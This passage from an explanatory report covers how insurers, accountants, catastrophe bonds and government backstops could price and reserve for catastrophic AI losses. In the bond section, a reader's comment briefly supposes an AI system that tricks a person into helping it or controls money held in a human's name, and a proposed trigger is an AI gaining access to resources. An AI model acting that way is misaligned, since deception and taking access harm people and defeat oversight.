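Vulnerability would be a curve showing how much a given fault costs a given kind of firm, depending on how many wrong answers staff catch and how long the fault lasts. Developers' tests don't provide this curve. Touzet and colleagues found that public estimates of AI risk are largely limited to measuring what models can do. They treat a capability score as an input to a risk model because it doesn't measure harm or likelihood. If a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, an insurer can't tell from that score how many of its clients will be hacked or how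 much each will lose.

The financial terms are harder to model than they look. The policies exist, but the same fault could bring claims under professional, cyber, general liability and directors' policies. Insurers would also have to decide whether complaints about one faulty version, received over eight months, count as one event or hundreds, which changes how many deductibles and limits apply. Treasury avoided both problems in the Ashburn exercise by telling insurers to treat the attack as a single event and to assume that a common exclusion, for failures of critical infrastructure, did not apply, but a court might rule differently.

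### What modellers have published on AI

CyberCube has gone furthest among the cyber modellers. On 1 September 2026, it announced six families of AI events and a framework called I2T2, which sorts AI's effects on insurance into information, intelligence, tactics and technology. The families described in CyberCube's *AI Catastrophe Risk* include failures in generated output, physical perils, adversarial exploitation and the failure of a supplier on which others depend. An insurer could use them as a checklist when reading its own policies. CyberCube also stresses that AI can cause harm while working as designed and without an attacker, so a catalogue of only outages and attacks would miss part of the risk.

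The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, in a paper described by Bolivar, calls accumulation from shared AI models difficult to model with existing approaches, because these failures are not bounded in place and time as natural disasters are. In a joint report summarised by Si (2026) in *AI-related systemic risks a challenge for insurance industry*, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurer Armilla argue that spreading policies across regions and industries gives too little protection when clients run nearly identical systems. They are right about regions but probably go too far about industries, because differences in use can greatly limit a shared failure. Armilla also sells the kind of cover that they recommend developing.

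*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) uses simulation to produce money figures for a different risk, heavy use of AI subscriptions. It treats a subscription as an insurance policy, in which the customer pays a fixed fee and the provider bears the cost of heavy use up to a cap. Simulating many customers shows how much money the provider should hold against a month of unusually heavy use. This works because the provider can see the cost of every prompt, whereas insurers have no comparable data on harm from AI.

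| Work | What it offers | Loss figures for harm caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | Six event families and a framework | None announced, categories only |
| Gallagher Re | Coverage gaps and reasons losses may correlate | None reported |
| Lockton Re and Armilla | Dependencies for underwriters to check | None reported |
| Touzet and colleagues | Methods for building risk models | None, a method |
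| Gomes | Simulated cost of heavy subscription use | None, a different risk |

An exceedance curve for AI losses would need an annual rate and a loss for every event, and none of the work in the table gives both. Treasury's three cyber curves are a more useful starting point. If an attacker hid a flaw in an AI coding assistant, as in Gen Re's example, the losses would reach insurers in much the same way as those from the operating-system worm, and a modeller could reuse the worm's costs per firm and change its rate and list of victims.

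### A government scenario exercise for AI

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the American government run an exercise like Treasury's for AI catastrophes. It would put into practice the pairing of storytellers and underwriters from *Dark Speculation*, which Carpenter co-wrote. RAND has run war games about losing control of AI, but existing games don't produce systematic estimates of total losses. Insurers know how to make such estimates, and the government can compel them to take part. By one estimate, more than 700 insurers took part in Treasury's exercise in 2017, while 57 firms joined the scenario exercises at Lloyd's in 2023. The whole terrorism programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year to run.

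The proposal describes a method and gives no loss figures for AI. It acknowledges that AI disasters might be global or trigger one another, and that an exercise on that scale could differ greatly from the present one. But it argues that a pandemic or a power cut costs about the same whether or not AI caused it, so insurers could reuse estimates they already make. It adds that people also thought terrorism was uninsurable in the autumn of 2001.

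The reply works for physical damage, but except in 2020, Treasury's exercise has not asked about liability policies, because it is hard to project what claims would follow an attack by a third party. This omission is tolerable for terrorism, since liability made up an estimated 12% of losses from the September 11 attacks, according to the Treasury report. It matters more for AI, because liability could be most of the loss if a foundation model gave bad advice to the customers of thousands of firms.

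Carpenter and colleagues also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. Treasury's current exercise cannot do this, because Treasury writes the scenario and doesn't ask how likely it is. An insurer has to report what an attack would cost even if it thinks the attack absurd. An AI version could also ask each insurer for the scenario's annual probability, and name the provider that fails so that all insurers report losses from the same event. The probabilities would vary widely, but a government deciding what to charge for a guarantee would at least see the range.

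## Reserving for AI liability with weighted scenarios

After a disaster, an insurer must record a reserve for it, often years before courts decide who owes what. If an AI fault leads to lawsuits, the insurer may record a weighted average of the possible outcomes, while the AI developer records only the most likely outcome of the same dispute.

### Why there is no reserve for next year's disaster

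An insurer that covers hurricanes makes money in quiet years and loses it in bad ones, so in the early 1970s some American insurers saved part of each premium in a fund. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Accounting Series Release No. 134* (1973), these insurers reasoned that premiums include an amount for large, irregular losses, so they should charge part of the cost to each year's accounts.

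In 1975 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, ended the practice of holding reserves for catastrophes that had not happened yet. A reserve is money owed, and in December an insurer owes nothing for a hurricane that may arrive the following August. Most of the houses it damages will be under policies that the insurer has not sold yet. These reserves also let managers smooth profits by adding money in good years and drawing it out in bad ones, which hides how risky the business is.

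Most large economies outside the United States use accounting rules from the International Accounting Standards Board. The board's *IFRS 17 Insurance Contracts* (2017) requires an insurer to count the chance of catastrophes under contracts it has already sold, but not under future ones. If a policy has six months left, the estimate includes the chance of a disaster in those six months. For one-year policies, insurers can usually just hold the unearned part of the premium instead.

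Insurers hold capital against later disasters, and capital is harder to build up than a reserve. Suppose an American insurer sells the $5 billion guarantee for $338 million a year, and three years pass without a loss. If we ignore its costs, it reports the $1.01 billion it has collected as profit and pays 21% federal tax. That leaves about $800 million, and its shareholders may want dividends. A tax-deductible reserve would keep the whole $1.01 billion in the company, though that is only about a fifth of the possible claim.

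Some countries do allow reserves for future catastrophes. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Unlike Many Countries, U.S. Doesn't Allow Cat Reserves for Future Events* (2011), Japanese insurers had to build them up until they matched a 1-in-70-year loss from natural catastrophes under fire policies. All six European countries studied in *Catastrophe Risk*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, allowed tax-deductible reserves in 2004. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Deductions for Catastrophic Risk Insurance Reserves* describes a US plan for similar reserves that would have been compulsory. *Catastrophe Risk* warned that insurers might replace other capital with the reserves, so the government would lose tax revenue for little extra insurance cover. That objection is weaker for a specialist AI insurer, which has little other capital to replace.

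An uninsured AI developer cannot record a reserve for future disasters either. Jorgensen and Mano explain in *FASB Statement No. 5* that uninsured American firms could record a charge for "self-insurance" until the FASB banned it in 1975. The ban matters less than it seems because a recorded charge sets no cash aside, as Deloitte's guide *Loss Contingencies and Commitments* stresses. The developer can still save cash or buy insurance.

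### One fault, five figures

Suppose an AI provider ships a faulty model, and hundreds of firms that built on it lose money and sue. The provider's contracts limit what it owes them. There is a 70% chance that the courts uphold those limits and the bill is $50 million. If they strike the limits down, there is a five-in-six chance that the bill is $500 million. There is a one-in-six chance that the firms' own customers also win the right to sue, which brings it to $5 billion. The three outcomes therefore have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%:

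0.70 × $50 million + 0.25 × $500 million + 0.05 × $5,000 million = $410 million

The mean is more than eight times the most likely outcome, and $250 million of it comes from the 5% case. To compare the rules, suppose that either an insurer or an uninsured developer must pay the whole bill.

| Who pays | Rules | Figure recorded, before discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | International accounting | $410 million plus a risk adjustment |
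| Insurer | European solvency | $410 million plus a risk margin |
| Insurer | American accounting | $410 million, or $168 million if it treats the $5 billion outcome as too remote |
| Developer | International accounting | More than $50 million, and up to about $410 million |
| Developer | American accounting | $50 million |

The insurer has little choice about the $410 million, because the IASB's international rules require it to use the probability-weighted mean of the full range of outcomes rather than the most likely one. The insurer then adds a risk adjustment, which is the compensation it requires for bearing the uncertainty, and may choose how to calculate it. If it charges 8% a year for the capital needed to survive the $5 billion outcome, as in the earlier pricing rule, the adjustment is 0.08 × ($5,000 million − $410 million), or $367 million for each year the dispute lasts.

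The insurer must also discount future payments, which can lower the reserve considerably because the largest cases take longest to resolve. If it would pay the $50 million after one year, the $500 million after three or the $5 billion after ten, the mean at 4% interest falls from $410 million to $314 million.

American insurers record the estimated cost of claims when the insured event happens, including claims that nobody has reported yet, according to the accounting guide *Concepts, Rules, and Examples*. State regulators require management's best estimate, which need not be the mean. American actuaries often use an average over "reasonably possible" outcomes. An actuary who considered the $5 billion outcome too remote to include would average the other two and get $168 million. American insurers also discount much less. According to PwC's *Short-duration claim costs*, the SEC's staff accept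 discounting if the insurer uses the same rates as in its filings with state regulators, or if the claims are settled and the payments are fixed.

Developers outside the United States mostly follow the IASB's *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets*. A firm records a liability if a past event has created an obligation and the firm will more likely than not have to pay. For many similar claims, such as product warranties, it uses the mean. For a single obligation, the most likely outcome may be the best estimate, but the firm must use a higher figure if the other outcomes are mostly higher, as they are here. The developer could argue for either method, since it faces hundreds of claims but one ruling decides them all. The IASB was revising the standard in May 2026, according to its *Cover paper*, but the proposals concern other parts of the rules.

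American developers record much less. *AU Section 337B*, from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, reproduces the 1975 rule that a firm records a loss only if the loss is probable and the firm can reasonably estimate it. In one example, a company expects to owe $2 million in extra tax, and a court might add $8 million. The company records the $2 million and discloses the possible $8 million in a note. The AI developer would similarly record $50 million and disclose a possible further $450 million. It must disclose the $5 billion only if that outcome is more than "remote". Deloitte notes that the rules attach no percentage to this word, so two developers could reasonably disagree about whether 5% is remote.

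If a firm thinks no figure in its range of possible losses is a better estimate than any other, it records the minimum, according to Deloitte's *Contingencies, Loss Recoveries, and Guarantees*. American insurers use the midpoint instead in their filings with state regulators. If an AI developer and its insurer both expected a lawsuit to cost between $50 million and $5 billion, and neither had a better estimate within that range, the developer would record $50 million and the insurer about $2.5 billion.

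A developer may also not have to disclose a fault that customers haven't noticed. Under the 1975 rule, if no potential claimant has shown awareness of a possible claim, the firm must disclose it only if it thinks somebody will probably make one. According to Deloitte's *History of Guidance on Contingencies*, the FASB proposed fuller disclosure in 2010 after investors complained that they could not judge the likelihood, timing and size of such losses. It later dropped the proposal.

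### Capital when a lawsuit takes years

Under Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, the reserve is the discounted mean plus a risk margin, originally 6% a year of the capital required. The insurer must also hold capital equal to the 99.5% VaR of its losses over one year.

If the courts settle the whole dispute within the year, the insurer may have to pay $5 billion against a reserve of $410 million, so it needs about $4.59 billion of capital. Suppose instead that the courts decide this year only whether the contractual limits stand, and the question of the firms' customers takes several more years. If the limits fall, the reserve rises to 5/6 × $500 million + 1/6 × $5,000 million, or $1.25 billion. The worst loss in the first year is then $840 million, so the insurer needs only that much capital.

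If the limits do fall, the insurer loses $840 million and immediately needs $3.75 billion for the next ruling. Other insurers with the same exposure would be seeking capital at the same time. The one-year rule suits hurricanes, whose costs are mostly clear within months, but it delays the warning for slow lawsuits.

Many insurers use a standard formula instead of their own model. For general liability claims, the formula charges roughly a third of the reserve, or about $135 million in this case. That may be reasonable for thousands of slip-and-fall claims, but here it would cover only 3% of the possible shortfall.

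### Where weighted scenarios go wrong

A list of scenarios can leave out the one that matters most. Suppose the insurer overlooked a 1% chance that courts in many countries hold the provider liable for $50 billion. Adding it, and scaling the other three probabilities down to 99%, gives:

| Figure | Three outcomes | With the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely outcome | $50 million | $50 million |
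| Mean | $410 million | $906 million |
| 99.5% VaR of the total bill | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Mean payout on a policy with a $400 million limit | $155 million | $157 million |

The mean more than doubles, but an American developer that records the most likely outcome would not change its balance sheet. The policy limit almost completely protects the insurer from the omission, so the developer would bear the extra $50 billion outcome.

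A developer that follows IAS 37 may not include the effect of a proposed liability law in its reserve until the law is virtually certain to be enacted. If a bill that would make AI providers liable for an existing fault has a 60% chance of passing, the developer must leave it out.

The weights are also hard to justify. Moving one percentage point from the $50 million outcome to the $5 billion outcome adds $49.5 million to the mean. Nobody could show from one unsettled lawsuit that the probability of the $5 billion outcome is 5% rather than 6%, and expert estimates of rare failures have the same problem. Managers whose bonuses depend on profit also have a reason to choose a lower probability.

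Modellers also tend to build their scenarios around the last event. If an insurer's last large software claim cost $80 million, it may choose outcomes of $40 million, $80 million and $160 million with weights of 25%, 50% and 25%, which give a mean of $90 million. The worst case is then only twice the last loss, even though the list looks balanced.

Finally, many claims may arrive years later. Actuaries usually estimate them from loss triangles. If insurers typically hear of 10% of the eventual cost in the first year, and first-year reports total $5 million, the final cost should be about $50 million. This calculation, the chain ladder method, relies on past claims having a stable pattern, and AI liability has no published triangles. The actuarial paper *Reserving Catastrophe Reinsurance* warns that even among familiar disasters, each catastrophe produces claims at its own speed.

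The Bornhuetter–Ferguson method, published in 1972, relies less on early reports. It adds the claims reported so far to the share of the original expected cost that should still be unreported. Here the total is $5 million + 0.9 × $410 million, or $374 million. The method keeps a quiet first year from wiping out the reserve, but the result depends mostly on the $410 million expected cost, and therefore on the disputed weights.

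### Asbestos

Asbestos is the best-known test of reserves for claims that arrive decades after a policy is sold. From the 1940s to the 1970s, insurers sold ordinary liability policies to American firms that made or used asbestos, mostly without charging for its dangers. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. In 1973 a federal appeals court held manufacturers liable to a worker they had failed to warn. In 1981 another court held that every insurer with a policy in force between a worker's first exposure and illness might have to pay. Johns-Manville, the largest manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982.

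Insurers therefore knew of the problem by the early 1980s, but estimates of its cost kept rising. The rating agency AM Best periodically estimated what American insurers would eventually pay after reinsurance:

| Date of estimate | Eventual cost to US insurers |
|---|---|
| Late 1990s | $40 billion |
| 2001 | $65 billion |
| 2012 | $85 billion |
| 2016 | $100 billion |

Unbiased estimates should have fallen about as often as they rose. Three rises in a row could be luck, but the growing number of defendants is a better explanation. When the manufacturers went bankrupt, lawyers began suing firms that had only used or installed asbestos products, and the number of defendants grew from about 300 in the early 1980s to more than 8,000 by 2002. Even a careful projection of the claims against known defendants would have left out most of the firms that later had to pay.

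After an AI fault, lawyers could likewise first sue the model's provider, then the firms that built products on it, and then their software suppliers and directors. General liability policies often neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI losses, as was once the case with asbestos. Claims should usually arrive sooner than they did for asbestos, because asbestos diseases take decades to develop and most faulty software does its damage sooner. Some harm could still take years to notice, such as early tumours missed by a scanning tool.

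Asbestos shows that reserves can be far too low for decades, but it doesn't show that this is the usual error, because people remember asbestos for how badly it went. Estimates can also be too high. AM Best cut its estimate for pollution clean-up from $56 billion to $42 billion. Before 2000, some forecasters expected up to $1 trillion of lawsuits over the millennium bug, a software fault shared by computers worldwide, but very few followed.

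### Loadings, claims-made cover and re-estimation

European actuaries add a loading for "events not in data", because Solvency II requires an average over all possible outcomes, including those missing from the insurer's records. In one method, actuaries assume that the records show only, say, the lower 99% of the true loss curve, and add an estimate for the rest. This is better than assuming the missing part is zero. But a 10% loading on the $410 million reserve adds only $41 million, which covers the omitted $50 billion outcome only if its chance is below about 0.08%. If the chance were 1%, the insurer would need a 121% loading.

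Insurers can more reliably limit late claims through the contract. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during the policy year, whenever the claim is made. A claims-made policy covers claims made during the policy year, usually only for harm after a date stated in the contract. Suppose a law firm relies on a faulty model in 2026 and its client sues in 2031. Under occurrence cover, the 2026 insurer pays, so it needs a reserve for claims it may not hear of for years. Under claims-made cover, the 2031 insurer pays, and it can set its price knowing what happened in the meantime.

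Asbestos was so expensive for insurers partly because they had sold occurrence policies. American professional and cyber policies are now mostly claims-made, but general liability cover usually is not. An insurer whose 2026 general liability policy does not mention AI could still receive claims under it in the 2040s.

Claims-made cover protects the insurer by moving some of the risk to its customers. After a large AI failure, insurers could exclude AI at the next renewal, just as claims begin to arrive. Firms can often buy "tail" cover, which extends the time for reporting claims after the policy ends. The accounting firm PwC notes that a policy may cap the price of this cover, and firms can also often report a known fault early so that later claims fall under the current policy. Neither option helps if nobody has found the fault yet.

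Regular re-estimation should correct early mistakes and help an insurer hold the right reserve, but the insurer can't collect more premium for policies it sold years ago. The asbestos estimates were revised for decades, each time too late to change the price. The IASB requires developers to review their estimates at every reporting date, and insurers must keep theirs current too. American insurers also publish tables, described in Deloitte's *Insurance Spotlight*, that show how their estimates for each year's claims have changed, so investors can see whether an insurer keeps revising upwards.

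### Simulating waves of lawsuits

Liability catastrophe models try to estimate such losses before the lawsuits start. A modeller typically takes these steps:

1. List products or activities that might cause widespread harm, such as a chemical in food packaging.
2. Estimate the chance that each one leads to mass litigation.
3. Draw which industries the claimants would sue, using data on who supplies whom.
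4. Draw the number of claimants, the share who win, their awards and the legal costs.
5. Assign the costs to policies and years, and apply the limits.
6. Repeat for thousands of simulated futures.

Two firms show how modellers carry out these steps. Praedicat scans scientific papers for evidence that a substance harms people, and estimates how likely researchers are to reach a consensus that would support lawsuits. Arium, which Verisk bought in 2017, focuses on how liability spreads along supply chains. Its simulation can include defendants that nobody has sued yet, which addresses the main error in the asbestos estimates.

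The later steps should carry over to AI fairly well. An insurer could record which clients build on a given model and which sell to consumers, then simulate lawsuits that spread from one group to the next. It could also split the legal question into parts. According to Jia and colleagues, a claimant usually has to show that they were harmed, that the provider breached a duty or contract, and that the breach caused the harm. Lawyers could dispute the probability of each part separately, as with the two rulings behind the 70%, 25% and 5% weights. These probabilities would be guesses, but it would be clear which one matters most.

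The early steps fit AI much less well. Scientific evidence against a chemical builds up over years, so modellers can anticipate lawsuits. Developers may replace an AI model before anybody has studied its effects. Many AI lawsuits also concern copyright, where the main uncertainty is often a point of law rather than whether a product makes people ill. A single appeal ruling could change the value of hundreds of cases in one day. Incident reports and early court filings might replace scientific papers as a warning signal.

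Jia and colleagues call simulation a promising direction because loss data are scarce, and say that regulators encourage it. Such a model would be difficult to test because there have been only a handful of mass litigations on the scale of asbestos, tobacco or opioids, and modellers already knew how those ended when they built their models. A useful test would be to run the model with only the information available in 1980 and see whether it assigns a reasonable probability to a $100 billion asbestos bill, although the modeller would have to avoid hindsight.

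## Pricing the extreme layer through catastrophe bonds and government guarantees

Capping payouts protects insurers, but someone still has to bear the losses above the caps. Anthropic warned in its listing documents, as National Law Review reports, that insurers may lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Investors and governments have far more money than insurers, so catastrophe bonds and public guarantees could supply the capacity to pay claims. But someone would still have to price them, with the same limited evidence that insurers have.

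Insurers have far too little capacity for extreme AI losses. OpenAI's insurance reportedly stops at about $300 million, according to CSIS. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* considers an AI catastrophe that does about $100 billion of direct damage, of which $300 million would cover 0.3%. The catastrophe could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover, as they did with terrorism insurance after September 11.

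### How a catastrophe bond works

A catastrophe bond passes the cost of a disaster to investors in these steps:

1. The firm that wants protection, called the sponsor, sets up a separate company that exists only to hold the money.
2. Investors buy, say, $100 million of bonds from that company, which keeps the cash in safe assets such as Treasury bills.
3. Each year the sponsor pays the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium.
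4. If the disaster defined in the contract happens, the company pays out some or all of the $100 million, and the investors lose that amount.
5. If the bond's term ends without a disaster, the investors get their money back.

The $100 million is set aside from the first day, so the payout doesn't depend on whether an insurer survives the disaster. But every dollar of cover needs a dollar of cash. A large hurricane insurer could add the $5 billion guarantee with only $40 million of extra TVaR, while a bond for the same cover would need the full $5 billion in cash. Investors diversify the risk themselves by holding small pieces of many bonds.

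### Rebuilding the price of an AI bond

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose that AI developers sponsor such bonds. They assume that investors would lose 2% of their money a year on average, and calculate the coupon as:

coupon = expected loss + multiple × expected loss

With a multiple of 4 to 6, the coupon is 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support a bond of about $350 million ($50 million / 0.14) to $500 million ($50 million / 0.10).

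Reti and Weil add the multiple on top of the expected loss, so investors would receive five to seven times what they expect to lose. They compare their multiple of 4 to 6 with historical multiples of roughly 2 to 5 from Artemis, a publication that tracks the catastrophe bond market. But the market usually quotes a multiple as the whole coupon divided by the expected loss. On that definition, a multiple of 4 to 6 would give a coupon of 8% to 12% and a bond of $417 million to $625 million.

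The 2% matters more, and Reti and Weil give it as their own estimate, without a calculation. The table shows how much cover $50 million a year would buy at other values. The last two columns use the earlier rule for hurricane bonds, twice the expected loss plus 5 percentage points.

| Expected annual loss | Coupon, Reti and Weil | Size of bond | Coupon, hurricane rule | Size of bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
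| 1% | 5–7% | $714 million–$1 billion | 7% | $714 million |
| 2% | 10–14% | $357–500 million | 9% | $556 million |
| 5% | 25–35% | $143–200 million | 15% | $333 million |

A high coupon also protects investors against a bad estimate. Investors who bought the bond at 10% to 14% would still make money on average if the true expected loss were 5%. They would lose money on average only if the estimate was too low by a factor of more than five to seven. That is a wide margin for a hurricane, but the two groups of experts in the earlier example disagreed about an AI catastrophe by a factor of 40.

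Cyber bonds are a rough comparison. In late 2023, insurers and reinsurers sold four, worth about $415 million in total, and agreed to pay investors roughly 9% to 13% a year above the return on safe assets. Reti and Weil's AI bond would be about as large as that whole first batch and cost only slightly more per dollar of cover. That price looks low to me, since investors in an AI bond would have no equivalent of the several commercial models that cyber bond investors could consult. Terrorism bonds have paid less. Pool Re, the British terrorism reinsurer, paid about 5.9% a year on a £75 million bond in 2019. The coupon alone doesn't show the expected loss, though, because a bond that covers only the most extreme attacks can pay little and still reward investors well.

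Reti and Weil think that regulation and growing confidence could expand the market to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. That would still cover only 3% to 5% of a $100 billion disaster. They add that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the risk would seem to be higher than developers or regulators assume. Investors could also refuse because they didn't understand the contract or couldn't check the 2% figure. Reti runs Exona Lab, a startup that measures AI risk, and so would benefit from a market that depends on such measurements.

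### What should make the bond pay

The contract has to define the disaster, and Reti and Weil describe three kinds of trigger:

- Court-awarded damages match the developer's losses well, but victims and investors could wait years for a ruling. Investors would have to leave their money in the bond until then.
- A parametric trigger is a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above some threshold. It pays quickly but may not match the harm.
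- An index trigger pays when AI losses across the whole industry pass a set amount. Nobody has to prove which developer was responsible, but a careless developer shares the benefit of the others' caution.

They suggest combining the first two, so that a technical event would move the money into escrow and a court's finding of liability would release it. This would reassure victims that the money exists, but they would still have to wait for the court's finding.

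The mismatch between a bond's trigger and the actual loss is called basis risk, and the bond's price may not reflect it. Suppose the disasters a developer fears happen in 2% of years. A parametric trigger pays out in half of those years, and in another 1% of years when no disaster has happened. Investors still expect to lose 2% a year, so they charge the same coupon as they would if the trigger matched the disasters exactly, but the developer has no cover for half of its disasters.

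Nobody has issued an AI catastrophe bond, and Leung and colleagues think this is because there is no accepted trigger. An outage or a rollback is easy to observe but may cause few insured losses, while a model that gives subtly wrong advice for months could cause large losses without any outage. One reader who commented on Reti and Weil's article asked how a trigger would treat an AI system that tricks a person into helping it, or money that a human owns in name while an AI controls it. Another objected that the worst catastrophes would leave no courts, measurements or industry.

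Reti and Weil also want the coupon to make developers safer. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge based on an independent rating of its safety practices. The surcharge would have to be large to matter. On a $100 million share of the bond, a surcharge of two percentage points would come to $2 million a year, while Reti and Weil say that the leading developers spend hundreds of millions annually on safety research and compliance.

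Developers could also influence the rating in their favour. CSIS notes that Weil has criticised a different plan, in which AI developers choose and pay their own verifiers, because credit rating agencies failed under the same arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis. Reti and Weil suggest a single index run by a standards body, which would prevent developers from shopping around for a lenient rater, but developers could still press that body for a lenient method.

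### A disaster that also hits the stock market

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane rarely moves the stock market. An AI disaster large enough to trigger a bond would probably make AI shares fall sharply, as Reti and Weil acknowledge. Investors would then lose on the bond just as the rest of their portfolio was falling.

Reti and Weil suggest that investors could buy the bond and bet against technology shares at the same time, but a full hedge would be expensive. Suppose a disaster wipes out a $100 million holding of the bond and AI shares fall by 40%. The investor would have to bet against $250 million of shares to break even. If those shares otherwise rise by 10% a year and the investor earns 4% on the cash from selling them, the hedge costs about $15 million in a normal year, more than the bond's coupon of $10 million to $14 million. Options that pay only in a crash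 might cost less, but their sellers would want compensation for the risk of the same disaster.

The link to share prices makes the bond more valuable to the developer that sponsors it, because the bond would provide cash after a disaster, when raising money by selling shares would be very hard. Developers might therefore accept a higher coupon than hurricane insurers do, and investors would probably demand one.

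### Nuclear liability

The US government guaranteed extreme losses from commercial nuclear power under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 after private insurers declined to cover the industry on their own. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes civilian nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but says the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear.

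The American nuclear scheme now has two layers of private money. The operator of a damaged reactor first uses its own insurance, which pays up to about $500 million. The second layer, about $13 billion according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, comes from the other operators, who contribute only after an accident. The law caps the industry's liability at the sum of the two layers, and Congress has committed to deciding what else to do for victims if the damage is larger. After a $20 billion accident, the two layers would pay about $13.5 billion, and compensation for the remaining $6.5 billion or so would depend on Congress.

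Shared liability gives operators a reason to care about each other's safety. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that members of the operators' mutual insurer must join. It inspects plants and spreads good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

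Economists disagree widely about how much the cap on liability is worth to the nuclear industry. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor a year in 1990, while the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008. Dubin and Rothwell extrapolated from the premiums operators paid for their first layer of insurance, which requires a strong assumption about how quickly accidents become rarer as they become larger.

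An invented example shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose each reactor has a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of an accident that costs more than $500 million, and that losses beyond this point follow a power law. The subsidy is the expected damage above $13.5 billion:

| Tail index | Chance that damage exceeds $13.5 billion | Average excess when it does | Subsidy per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
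| 2 | 1 in 7.3 million | $13.5 billion | $1,900 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1.4 million | $27 billion | $19,000 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 375,000 | $135 billion | $360,000 |

The largest subsidy is almost 200 times the smallest, even though each row assumes the same chance of an accident that uses up the first layer. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, all three subsidies would be ten times as large. An estimate of the subsidy in an AI scheme would be just as sensitive to such assumptions, and there is even less evidence about how likely AI losses are to use up the first layer.

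*Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that the nuclear scheme has earned the government modest net revenue, but this doesn't show that the government charged enough. A guarantor that sold the $5 billion guarantee for $1 a year would also make a profit in 249 years out of 250. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, explains that the government set each fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could not lower its fee by running the plant more safely.

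### Terrorism reinsurance

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 charges insurers nothing in advance for the government's guarantee. If the Treasury secretary certifies an attack as terrorism, each insurer bears a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines. The government pays 80% of the losses above the deductible. An insurer with $2 billion of those premiums and $1 billion of terrorism losses would pay the first $400 million and 20% of the remaining $600 million, or $520 million in all. The government would pay the other $480 million.

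Treasury can recover some of this money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies. Customers pay it whether or not they were likely targets, so it gives nobody a reason to take precautions before an attack. According to CSIS, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that the scheme is in practice a subsidy and cites evidence that it has encouraged risk-taking.

The scheme would also miss many AI losses. It can cover a cyberattack only if the Treasury secretary certifies the attack as terrorism, so a faulty update that hit thousands of firms would not count. CSIS therefore wants any AI law to define in advance the kind of model failure it covers, the size of loss that triggers it and the official who decides. It cites the $1.4 billion dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers, which lasted until 2024, over whether the policies' exclusion for acts of war applied to the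 2017 NotPetya attack.

### Proposals for AI

CSIS prefers the nuclear model because it uses public money only after private money runs out. It cites a sketch from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* in which each developer has about $500 million of private cover, with an industry pool in the low tens of billions above that.

Such a pool would have far fewer members than the nuclear one. About 95 American reactors sharing $13 billion would each owe roughly $137 million, while five AI developers sharing $20 billion would each owe $4 billion. If the developer that caused the disaster went bankrupt, the other four would owe $5 billion each, just after their share prices had fallen. A nuclear accident could hurt every operator too, but most would still have customers who need electricity. AI developers would probably have to pay part of their pool in cash in advance.

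CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but introduce it last, after a public database of AI incidents has made the risk easier to measure. Sceptics expect the private market to cope, and CSIS replies that an unused backstop would cost nothing. That is true of cash payments, but the $5 billion guarantee has an expected cost of $20 million a year even in years without a claim, and it can make developers less careful long before anyone draws on it.

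In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout proposes that developers of the most capable models bear limited, strict and exclusive liability for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Strict liability means that victims would not have to prove fault, and exclusive liability means that they could claim only against the developer, not against firms that built products on its model. The law would also cap this liability and require developers to insure it.

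Trout argues that a liability cap need not make developers careless, because bankruptcy already limits what they can lose. The owners of a firm with $50 billion of assets would lose no more in a $200 billion disaster than in a $50 billion one. A legal cap of $200 billion would therefore give the firm a larger financial stake in avoiding disaster, as long as it had to buy insurance for the full amount. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful.

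It is hard to see who would sell the cover. With a 0.4% annual chance of a $200 billion loss, the expected loss is $800 million a year, and the 99.5% TVaR is $160 billion. Under the earlier pricing rule, with an 8% charge for capital, a specialist insurer would need a premium of about $13.5 billion a year. Trout expects insurers to pool their capacity, as they do for nuclear plants, but the nuclear pool offers only about $500 million per site. A cap that private insurers could meet would probably be far below $200 billion. It might also be below the developer's own assets, which would reduce what the owners have at stake.

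Trout's later article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues for an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophes and encourages a single specialist insurer, ideally one that the developers own together. Such an insurer would have no rivals to undercut it and good reason to inspect its few customers. Trout now works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, although AIUC didn't fund the article.

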